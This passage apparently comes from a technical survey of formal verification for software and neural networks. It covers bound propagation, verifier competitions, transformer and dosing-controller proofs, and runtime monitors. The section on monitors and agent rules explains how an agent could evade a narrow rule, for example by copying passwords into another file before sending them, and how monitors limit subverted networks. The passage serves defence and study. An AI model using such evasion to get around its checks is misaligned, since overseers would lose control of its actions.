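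He contrasts a proof with a bug report, which a person can read and confirm. One example is enough to show that a program fails on some input, but one mistake in a definition can invalidate a claim about all inputs. He also doubts that every part of a program has a notion of correctness. A database is like a car's engine, with a simple interface that one can specify, but a user interface is more like the seat, for which no formula exists.

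More careful wording makes a weak theorem easier to notice, since readers who see "verified never to crash" may ask what else the program should do. But it can't establish whether a property is the right one.

### Hoare on software without proofs

Hoare and others had warned that unproved software would be dangerously unreliable, but by the 1990s it had turned out better than they expected. Hoare (1996) tried to explain why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof*, which cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, mostly in two cases of wrong radiation doses. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, although delivered programs typically had one to ten errors per thousand lines.

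Hoare found most of the explanation in ordinary engineering. Managers made designers defend their decisions before experienced colleagues. Good teams treated a failed test as evidence of a fault in their methods and corrected those as well as the code. Programmers also built in large safety margins. Some telephone systems constantly ran programs that reset implausible entries in their tables, which raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Resetting an entry may drop a call, so Hoare would not have recommended the technique for air traffic control.

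The success of plain debugging was harder to explain, since removing bugs one at a time should make little difference to a program that has a great many. Hoare suggested that a few bugs cause trouble almost immediately, while most hardly ever do. People use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways, so the first users soon run into most of the troublesome bugs. In a mature system, a typical remaining error might recur once in five thousand years. If users still find a hundred new errors a year, the system must contain about half a million. Correcting every error they report would take a thousand years to lower the error rate by a fifth.

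He credited formal methods with a small direct role in this and a large indirect one. Structured programming, type checking and local variables had become everyday practice, and research on proofs had helped show why they make programs easier to reason about. He recommended proof itself for the parts of a system where errors depend on timing, such as the code that keeps parallel processes from interfering with each other. These errors can escape every test for years and then cause a failure that costs millions.

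Hoare's explanation works for users who run into bugs by chance. But an attacker searches on purpose for the rare input that triggers a bug, and so do the AI systems that now find flaws fuzzing had missed for years. Even if an error would turn up by chance only once in five thousand years, its rarity offers little protection against them.

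## What can be proved about a neural network

Someone could say what each part of seL4 or CompCert was for. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes networks as programs that emerge from data, without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation. We can still prove things about such a program, but writing down what we want to prove is much harder.

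### A program that always stops

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs using fixed weights, adds a fixed constant to each sum, and applies a simple function to each result. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Such a network is a program made of assignments and conditionals, with no loops. Every run therefore finishes, so partial and total correctness coincide, and a proof needs no loop invariant or variant.

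Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers:

```
y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)
```

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the difference if x₁ is larger. Bollig's second network has the same structure but less convenient weights:

```
y = 0.24 × ReLU(0.33 × x₁ + 0.2 × x₂)
  + 0.84 × ReLU(−0.1 × x₁ + 1.13 × x₂)
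  + 0.97 × ReLU(1.03 × x₁ − 1.03 × x₂) + 0.07
```

It is less clear what this one computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to approximate the maximum. But for 10 and 0 it returns 10.853, because the second ReLU gives 0 when x₂ is much smaller than x₁, and the sum of the other terms is then too large. Trying to prove that the output is always within 0.1 of the maximum for inputs between 0 and 10 would reveal this error.

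That specification exists only because the maximum has a formula. Most people use networks for tasks that have no formula, such as recognising dogs in photographs. Bollig points out that if we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need the network.

### The verification problem and local robustness

The neural network verification problem asks whether a triple of this form is true:

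{x ∈ X} y := N(x) {y ∈ Y}

Here X is a region of inputs, N is the network and Y is the set of permitted outputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the same problem in the negative, as most tools do, by asking whether any input in X leads to an unsafe output. If none does, the triple is true.

In principle, Dijkstra's weakest preconditions solve this problem, because the program has no loops. But every ReLU is a conditional that can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of branches. A practical verifier has to avoid checking most of them individually.

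Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could change the answers of accurate image classifiers. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, for a distance ε, if it gives the same class to every input whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest, so the postcondition is that the original class keeps a higher score than every other.

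Even a small region contains far too many inputs to test. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each normally one of 256 levels. If each number can change by at most one level up or down, the region contains up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images.

Local robustness doesn't require the original answer to be right, so a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image and implies nothing about a new photograph outside that neighbourhood. The distance that defines the neighbourhood is also a poor measure of how similar pictures look to people, since moving a picture one pixel to the left can change thousands of values by large amounts.

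Some researchers choose more realistic regions, though these can still be narrow. One set of test problems covers the images that a camera would record if it moved by up to a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a second network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the proof covers a range of slants. That proof is relevant only to the extent that the images the second network produces resemble real slanted digits.

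Richer specifications are possible when a network replaces something people can already describe. For example, if a network predicts where a record lies in a database, one can require that its error stay below a limit for every key in an interval.

### Bounds on a small network

The main methods are easiest to see on a network that one can work through by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

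We want to prove that y ≤ 1. We can see this is true because y is the absolute value of x, but a verifier can use only the weights.

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is true but too weak, because the method bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same x and cannot both be 1 at once.

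Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each ReLU with a straight line in x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining the two ends of its graph. Similarly, ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two bounds add up to 1, which proves the property.

One can also split the region at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1. Interval bounds are enough to prove y ≤ 1 in each half, so it holds throughout the region.

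Linear bounds aren't always enough by themselves. Consider

d = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x

on the same region. The first two terms add up to x, so d is always 0. To bound d from above we need a lower bound on ReLU(−x), because d subtracts it. Any line −a × x with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do. Together with the upper line for ReLU(x), this gives d ≤ ½ + (a − ½) × x. The choice a = 0 gives a bound of 1, and the best choice, a = ½, gives ½. No choice gives 0. After a split on the sign of x, both ReLUs are straight lines, and the bound becomes exact.

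| Method | Bound on y (true maximum 1) | Bound on d (true maximum 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Linear bounds with a = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds with a = ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Split, then linear bounds | 1 | 0 |

All of these methods are sound because each enclosure contains every value that the network can produce. Some tools use zonotopes instead of lines. A zonotope is a box that has been stretched, sheared and possibly flattened into fewer dimensions. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a layer's weighted sums turn one zonotope exactly into another, so only the ReLUs add error. If the enclosure lies inside the permitted outputs, so do the true outputs. Otherwise the verifier has proved nothing, because the network may never produce the forbidden values in the enclosure.

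Branch and bound combines the two ideas. It bounds the output over the whole region and stops if that proves the property. If not, it looks for a real counterexample, often by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input, and treats each part the same way.

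Once every ReLU's input has a fixed sign on a part of the input region, a ReLU network is linear on that part and a standard method gives an exact answer. With exact arithmetic, the search therefore always ends, though it may take impractically long. The number of parts depends mostly on the unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the region. A test generator called Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs but the same output, which makes the same property harder to prove.

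### Reluplex and NP-completeness

In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier that gave exact answers. It extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treated the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allowed values that didn't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repaired these violations one at a time, and split a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs kept failing.

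The same paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy because it only requires running the network. We can show that finding one is hard by turning logical formulas into networks. Suppose the variables a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. If y₁ is 1 minus the sum of such terms, one for each clause, then y₁ = 1 exactly when the whole formula is true.

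A network's inputs can also be fractions, so it needs a second output to exclude them. The expression ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − ½) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these expressions over all the variables. Some input with values between 0 and 1 then gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the formula can be true. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any given formula of this kind can be true. An efficient method for deciding this would also give efficient methods for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, and few experts think such a method exists.

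Like undecidability, this result concerns the worst case. But *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that it is one reason why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but may answer "don't know".

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system chooses the one with the lowest score. One of the ten properties tested requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This property specifies what the network should do over a large region of inputs, so it is more meaningful than robustness around a few examples.

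The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### The 2026 competition

These results come from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in the main track. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

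The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The α in its name stands for slopes like a above, which it adjusts to tighten the bounds, and the β for its way of building the splits into those bounds. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This share of 94 per cent is flattering, since 1,080 of the problems concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Without them the share is 91 per cent. The results also vary a great deal from one set to another:

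| Problem set | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of only +1 and −1 in most layers | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

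A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The proofs about VGG-16 are possible partly because some of the input regions allow only a few pixels to change. For the traffic signs, no tool proved any property, and all 36 results are counterexamples.

The shares also don't show how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary image, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems leave out images that a simple method could already verify. Better evidence comes from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be both accurate and easy to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it failed to reach an answer in only 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs.

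Making those networks verifiable reduced their accuracy. One of them classifies 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the tool also proved for 66 per cent that no change of up to two levels per value alters the answer. When Kaulen trained the same design to withstand changes of eight levels, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and networks trained for accuracy alone have long classified well over 90 per cent of its images correctly.

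A tool called vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code. The organisers judged none of its answers wrong, although nobody has proved the tool itself correct.

If a tool in the competition claims that a property holds, the organisers accept the claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. They don't require a proof that a Lean-style kernel could check, so a tool can earn marks by guessing. The entrant SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and claims that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They earned full marks on two problem sets, but two answers on a third set were wrong. Some penalties for other tools were for missing or invalid counterexamples. The organisers would eventually like tools to supply proofs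 that others can check.

### Transformers

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify than the networks above. Their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies the input by fixed weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

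Linear relaxation requires bounding a product q × k by a plane. If both numbers lie between −1 and 1, the plane q − k + 1 is never below the product, because (q + 1) × (k − 1) is never positive. But at q = 1 and k = −1, the plane gives 3 while the product is −1. The plane k − q + 1 gives exactly −1 there but is equally loose at the opposite corner, q = −1 and k = 1. Taking the smaller of the two at each point gives a much better bound, but the result isn't a plane, and the number of cases would grow rapidly if it were passed through many layers.

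Liu and colleagues solve the problem by writing the smaller of A and B as A − ReLU(A − B), which lets them use existing techniques for bounding ReLUs. They tested the method on ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with 140 tasks for each. For most tasks it gave tighter results than the best earlier method, but it took longer.

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and three attention heads, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one. They classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Although the problems allow each pixel value to change by only one level, α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200, but its score needs confirmation because it received ten penalties for wrong answers on other sets. This set is unlikely to expose a wrong claim, because the people who chose the problems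 had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It checks the next word the model predicts after small changes to its input. But the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor, and only tests show that the factor is large enough, so the results are not proofs.

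### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network loops over a sequence, applying the same layer once for each item and passing some numbers from each step to the next. Bollig's lecture notes include the result that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether it accepts at least one input sequence.

This is because a single exact number can hold unlimited information. A network can store a stack of bits as a number s between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero bit and 3 for a one bit. To push a bit b, it replaces s with (s + 2b + 1)/4. To read the top bit, it computes 4s − 2 and clamps the result to the range 0 to 1, which two ReLUs can do. With two such stacks, a network can imitate any computer program, so the halting problem applies to the network too.

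The proof needs exact numbers of any length, so it doesn't apply to a real computer, whose memory is finite. If the sequence has a maximum length, one can write out the steps as a long feedforward network and verify that network.

### Rounding

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. A proof about the real-valued network can therefore be false of the program that people run. Take this network of two layers:

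```
h = ReLU(x + 16777216)
y = h − 16777216
```

Over the real numbers, y equals x for every x between 1 and 2, so we can prove that y ≥ 1. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only even numbers. For x = 1, the exact sum is 16,777,217, which the computer rounds to 16,777,216, and y becomes 0.

If the computer combined the two constants first, it would get the right answer. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Trained networks rarely have weights as extreme as these, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But a tiny error can change the class of an input on the border between two classes, and an attacker can look for such inputs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that numerical errors can make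 a robustness claim false even though a verifier has accepted it. Verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic to compute their own bounds, so they have to round each bound in the safe direction.

The VNN-COMP organisers have changed what counts as a counterexample. In earlier years they accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside those limits. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers didn't use the result against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed program also rounds.

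A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 C programs, from single functions to whole networks, for testing verifiers that do this. The right answer for each program is known in advance, in some cases because the researchers tested every input.

### What a network file means

To prove anything about a network, a verifier needs an exact definition of the function that the network's file describes. Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format and specifications in the VNN-LIB language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the first version of that language. It had no formal grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It had no way to state whether numbers were real or floating-point,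 and it did not define the mathematical problem that a specification represents.

Version 2.0, announced in December 2025, fixes the grammar and requires a type for each input and output, so a specification about 32-bit numbers now differs visibly from one about 64-bit numbers. One specification can also refer to several networks, for example to state that two of them always agree to within some error.

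The mathematical question was harder to define because ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing a semantics for part of the format since 2024 but has announced no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB in terms of a "network theory", a list of everything that a network format must specify, including the function that each network computes. They checked the definitions in the proof assistant Agda. This approach makes clear what ONNX lacks, but someone still has to write the network theory for it.

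TorchLean brings the network into a proof assistant. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process as a chain of conversions from the training program to an exported file to the verifier, any of which may change what the network computes. For instance, if a conversion treats the edges of an image differently, the resulting proof is valid but applies to a different network from the one that was trained.

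In TorchLean, a programmer defines the network once in Lean, as a graph of basic operations. The same graph can work on exact real numbers for proofs, on 32-bit numbers for running the network, or on intervals for computing bounds. An outside tool such as α,β-CROWN can do the search, and Lean checks the certificate it returns, so nobody has to trust the search. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors, and George and colleagues mark that code as an assumption.

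It is uncertain how far this will scale. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network can crash a proof assistant, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. He also counts more than 3,500 types of operation in PyTorch, the most common library for building networks, of which TorchLean covers only some.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing scales to large networks, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses.

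Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if f gives class A to a noisy copy of an image with probability p > ½, then g gives class A to every image within a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) of the original. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

This theorem is exact, but p is unknown and must be estimated by sampling. Suppose that f gives class A to all of 1,000 noisy copies. If p were below 0.993, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand. With image values scaled from 0 to 1, taking 0.993 as the lower limit for p and σ = 0.5 gives a distance of about 1.2. For an image with 3,072 values, this covers every change of up to five levels in each value. The certificate can be wrong only if p is below 0.993 and all 1,000 copies were given class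 A by chance. More samples can reduce that risk to any level above zero.

The method needs only to run f, so it works for networks of any size and design, including those that no verifier can handle. However, the guarantee applies to g, not f, and each answer takes many runs of f. Too much noise makes the images hard to classify. In practice, g must also estimate the most common answer from a sample, so it can occasionally return a different one.

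The probability here concerns the random noise. If the certificate is right, it covers every image within the distance. Other methods offer a weaker guarantee. For large networks, NNV, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, has an option that uses conformal prediction to estimate a range that will contain most outputs, based on a sample of inputs. Such a result allows a small share of the inputs to violate the property, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

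## Guarantees for systems that contain learned components

We can state local robustness exactly, but it is seldom what people want from a network. They want a car to recognise pedestrians or a chatbot to be harmless, and nobody has an exact definition of either.

Researchers have found several ways to work around this. Some prove a narrower property of the network, one that can be written as a formula, and show that it is enough to make the whole system safe. Others verify only the software around the network. A few try to prove facts about how the network works internally.

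### A network that chooses drug doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of the drug damages the kidneys, and too little fails to cure the patient. Nobody has a formula for the right dose, but it is easy to specify that the concentration in the blood must never exceed the limit L.

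Every 12 hours the network takes five numbers (the drug's concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs. A network verifier can prove a property of a single decision, but it doesn't model how doses build up in the body over weeks. Some tools analyze the network together with its environment, but their approximation errors grow with every step, so their guarantees cover only a limited period.

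Sirman and colleagues therefore split the proof in two. They start with a standard model that treats the body as a single volume V. If kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it removes it, a dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

```
C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑ × t) − e^(−kₐ × t))
```

This peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The peak height is a fixed multiple of the dose. For example, if kₐ is twice kₑ, the two exponentials at the peak are ½ and ¼, and the height is D/(2V).

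They need the network to keep c plus the peak of the next dose at or below L, for every concentration c between 0 and L. Suppose the limit is 40 milligrams per litre, V is 50 litres and kₐ is twice kₑ. At a concentration of 30, the next dose may add at most 10, so it can be at most 1,000 milligrams. Because the peak is a fixed multiple of the dose, this property is linear, and the network verifier Marabou can check it.

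The rest is an induction on the number of doses, which Sirman and colleagues carried out in Rocq. Suppose the concentration has never exceeded L and is c when the next dose is due. Doses are far enough apart that every earlier one has passed its peak, so the earlier doses together contribute at most c from then on. The new dose adds at most its own peak. By the network's property, the total stays within L until the following dose, when the same argument applies. Staying within L is therefore an invariant of the treatment loop, and it holds however long the treatment lasts.

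A language called Vehicle connects the two parts. It generates both the queries for Marabou and the statements for Rocq from one specification. The Rocq proof treats kₐ, kₑ and V as variables, so it covers every patient, while Marabou checks the network for one patient's values at a time.

The exponentials are usually irrational, so the specification uses upper and lower bounds on them, which must be swapped when kₐ is smaller than kₑ. The paper's prose reverses the signs, but the specification is correct. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, which appear when it negates "at most L" to look for a counterexample. Sirman and colleagues therefore proved "less than L" for concentrations up to 99 per cent of the limit. For the last 1 per cent, they proved that the dose is smaller than a tiny ε, and the system must treat such a dose as zero.

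Teuber and colleagues had earlier divided a proof about aircraft collision avoidance in much the same way. They started with a set of manoeuvres already known to be safe and derived from it the conditions the network had to satisfy.

### What the dosing proof leaves out

Sirman and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Rocq accepts the network's property as an axiom, because Vehicle doesn't supply a proof that Rocq could check. A bug in Marabou or in the translation could therefore make the theorem worthless. They trained the network on 50 simulated patients whose doses came from a simple rule, and never evaluated how well it treats patients. The theorem sets no lower limit on the drug, so a controller that gave practically none would satisfy it.

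The model of the body raises more doubts:

- The equations describe a drug that the patient swallows. The gut absorbs hardly any vancomycin, so doctors treat severe infections by giving it into a vein.
- The theorem's total counts only the doses that the controller has given, although patients may start with some of the drug in their blood. If a patient starts at 30 and the first dose adds 10, the theorem's total peaks at 10 instead of 40. The same argument would work with the old drug included, provided that its contribution only falls, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.
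- Marabou checked white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. A healthy person can have about 4,000, so a patient who recovers may leave the range that the proof covers.
- Damaged kidneys remove the drug more slowly. If kₑ halves in the example above, 1,000 milligrams can add 12.6 instead of 10, and the proof no longer covers that dose.

A better model could fix each of these without changing the method. Sirman and colleagues expect the method to work for many systems whose response to each action has a single peak. It requires finding a property of the network that is simple enough for a verifier to check and strong enough for the theorem, and some systems have no such property.

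### A monitor around an arbitrary network

Another approach is to assume nothing about the network and check each action before it takes effect. Consider a vehicle that is d metres from a stop line and moving at v metres a second, both whole numbers. Each second a network N proposes to speed up by 1, keep the same speed or brake by 1, and the vehicle then moves at its new speed for a second:

```
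while true do
  a := N(d, v);
  if not allowed(d, v, a) then a := −1;
  v := max(0, v + a); d := d − v
```

If the vehicle brakes every second, it travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 more metres, which is v × (v − 1)/2. The invariant is that d is at least this distance. It implies that d is never negative, so the vehicle never crosses the line.

Suppose the network proposes a new speed w. After the move, d − w metres are left and the vehicle needs w × (w − 1)/2 of them to stop, so the monitor allows the proposal only if d ≥ w × (w + 1)/2. It always allows braking, which preserves the invariant, and replaces anything that isn't one of the three actions with braking. With 12 metres left and a speed of 4, it decides as follows:

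| Proposal | New speed | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 5 | 15 | blocked |
| Keep speed | 4 | 10 | allowed |
| Brake | 3 | 6 | allowed |

The proof does not depend on what N computes. It treats a as an arbitrary value, so the guarantee holds even if the network is badly trained or an attacker controls it. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that a proof can likewise rule out subversion by much more capable systems without anyone having to foresee the method.

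The network, however, must have no way to reach the motor except through the monitor, and no way to change the monitor's memory. seL4's integrity proof establishes this kind of property. If N never returns, the program above never brakes, so a real monitor must brake if N has not returned by the end of the second.

A weaker monitor might check only that the next move doesn't cross the line. It would let the vehicle speed up to 5 metres a second, 7 metres from the line. Even with full braking, the vehicle would have 3 metres left, then none, and would cross the line at 2 metres a second. A monitor therefore has to check both that the next state isn't bad and that the vehicle can still avoid bad states from there.

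The braking distance provides this knowledge for a vehicle, but usually nobody has such a formula for an AI agent that handles email or bookings. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring was the most mature way of applying formal methods to agents and the only one in production use. But the guarantees covered only one or a few steps ahead.

### Sensors, rules and unfinished tasks

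The monitor uses the measured distance, which may differ from the real one. If the sensor reads 15 metres when the distance is 12, the monitor lets the vehicle speed up, and the vehicle can no longer stop before the line. When the error has a known limit, the monitor can subtract that limit from every reading. But if the reading comes from a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, the error has no such limit, because the network may miss a pedestrian. Safety then still depends on the detection network, even though the monitor removes the need to trust the network that steers. A vehicle that uses radar and stops for any solid object doesn't need to recognise pedestrians, but it also stops for many harmless objects.

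The proof also assumes that braking works, which may not be true on ice. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a robot arm for catching space debris. Its developers wrote 20 formal requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place. They checked some with Dafny before running the system and others with monitors while it ran. The monitors detected faults the developers had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

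Similar filters exist for text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes "shield layers" that set the probability of every forbidden output to zero. Such a layer can guarantee that a model's text follows a given grammar. The text may still be false or harmful, because a grammar does not describe truth or harm.

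Rules for agents have the same limitation. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists several recent systems that check agents against rules. One expresses an agent's intended actions as logical constraints and checks them before the agent acts. Another, AgentFlow, uses a solver to check policies about where data may go. The protection depends heavily on the choice of rule. An agent could obey a rule against sending the file "passwords.txt" and still copy the passwords into another file and send that. A rule that covers every copy of the data would prevent this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatic translations of rules from ordinary language into logic usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

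Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure a good outcome either. In one study covered by the survey, a monitor intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions of agents that carried out transactions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. For example, if a monitor allows an agent to cancel a customer's flight and then blocks the new booking, both decisions may be correct, but the customer has no flight. In the vehicle example, a network that always proposed to brake would be safe but would never reach its destination.

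### Proofs based on how a network works

A third possibility is to examine how the network works. The previous section began with a small network that computes the larger of two numbers exactly. We could confirm this for whole numbers from 0 to 63 by running the network on all 4,096 pairs. The algebraic argument in that section takes two lines and covers all numbers, because it uses knowledge of how the network computes its answer.

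In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 17 million inputs, so a computer can check them all. The researchers wrote 102 strategies for proving a bound with less computation. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave better bounds.

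The main obstacle was noise in the trained weights. Suppose an output contains 1,000 error terms, each +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.3. But unless a proof establishes that they cancel, it has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. The models in the study were tiny, and a large language model has far more such terms.

Hadad and colleagues instead use network verifiers to prove facts about circuits, which are small parts of a network that seem to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a candidate circuit by replacing the outputs of all other parts with constants, often 0, and checking whether the result stays the same, usually on a sample of inputs. A circuit that passes may still behave differently from the network on other inputs, even very similar ones.

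Hadad and colleagues require the outputs of circuit and network to differ by at most δ for every input within a given distance of the sample. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and ask α,β-CROWN to prove the bound on the difference. Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound. On four small image networks, the average results were:

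| Images | Components | Circuit size from sampling | Circuit size with proof | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

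All the circuits found with proof were robust because the search accepts only robust circuits. They needed only a few more components. Sampling took less than a second in each case.

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but a circuit can stop working when any single component is removed and still not be the smallest one possible. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network whose output is the exclusive-or of six components. (The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when they differ.) The network's output always equals the input x₂. The first component is x₂, and the second and third are both x₁. These three form a correct circuit because the two copies of x₁ cancel, and removing any one of the three makes it wrong. Removing both copies of x₁ together, however, leaves a correct circuit containing only the first component.

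This cannot happen if adding components to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. Removing one component at a time then leads to a circuit from which nothing more can be removed without making it incorrect, though a different circuit might be smaller. The researchers proved that their tests have this property under certain conditions. One condition is that the circuit must also stay correct when the other components take any values they could have on a suitable range of inputs, instead of only 0.

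Such a proof shows that a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output near certain inputs. Someone still has to work out what those components do and whether the behaviour is desirable. The method also depends on network verifiers, which cannot yet handle the largest models.

### Guaranteed safe AI

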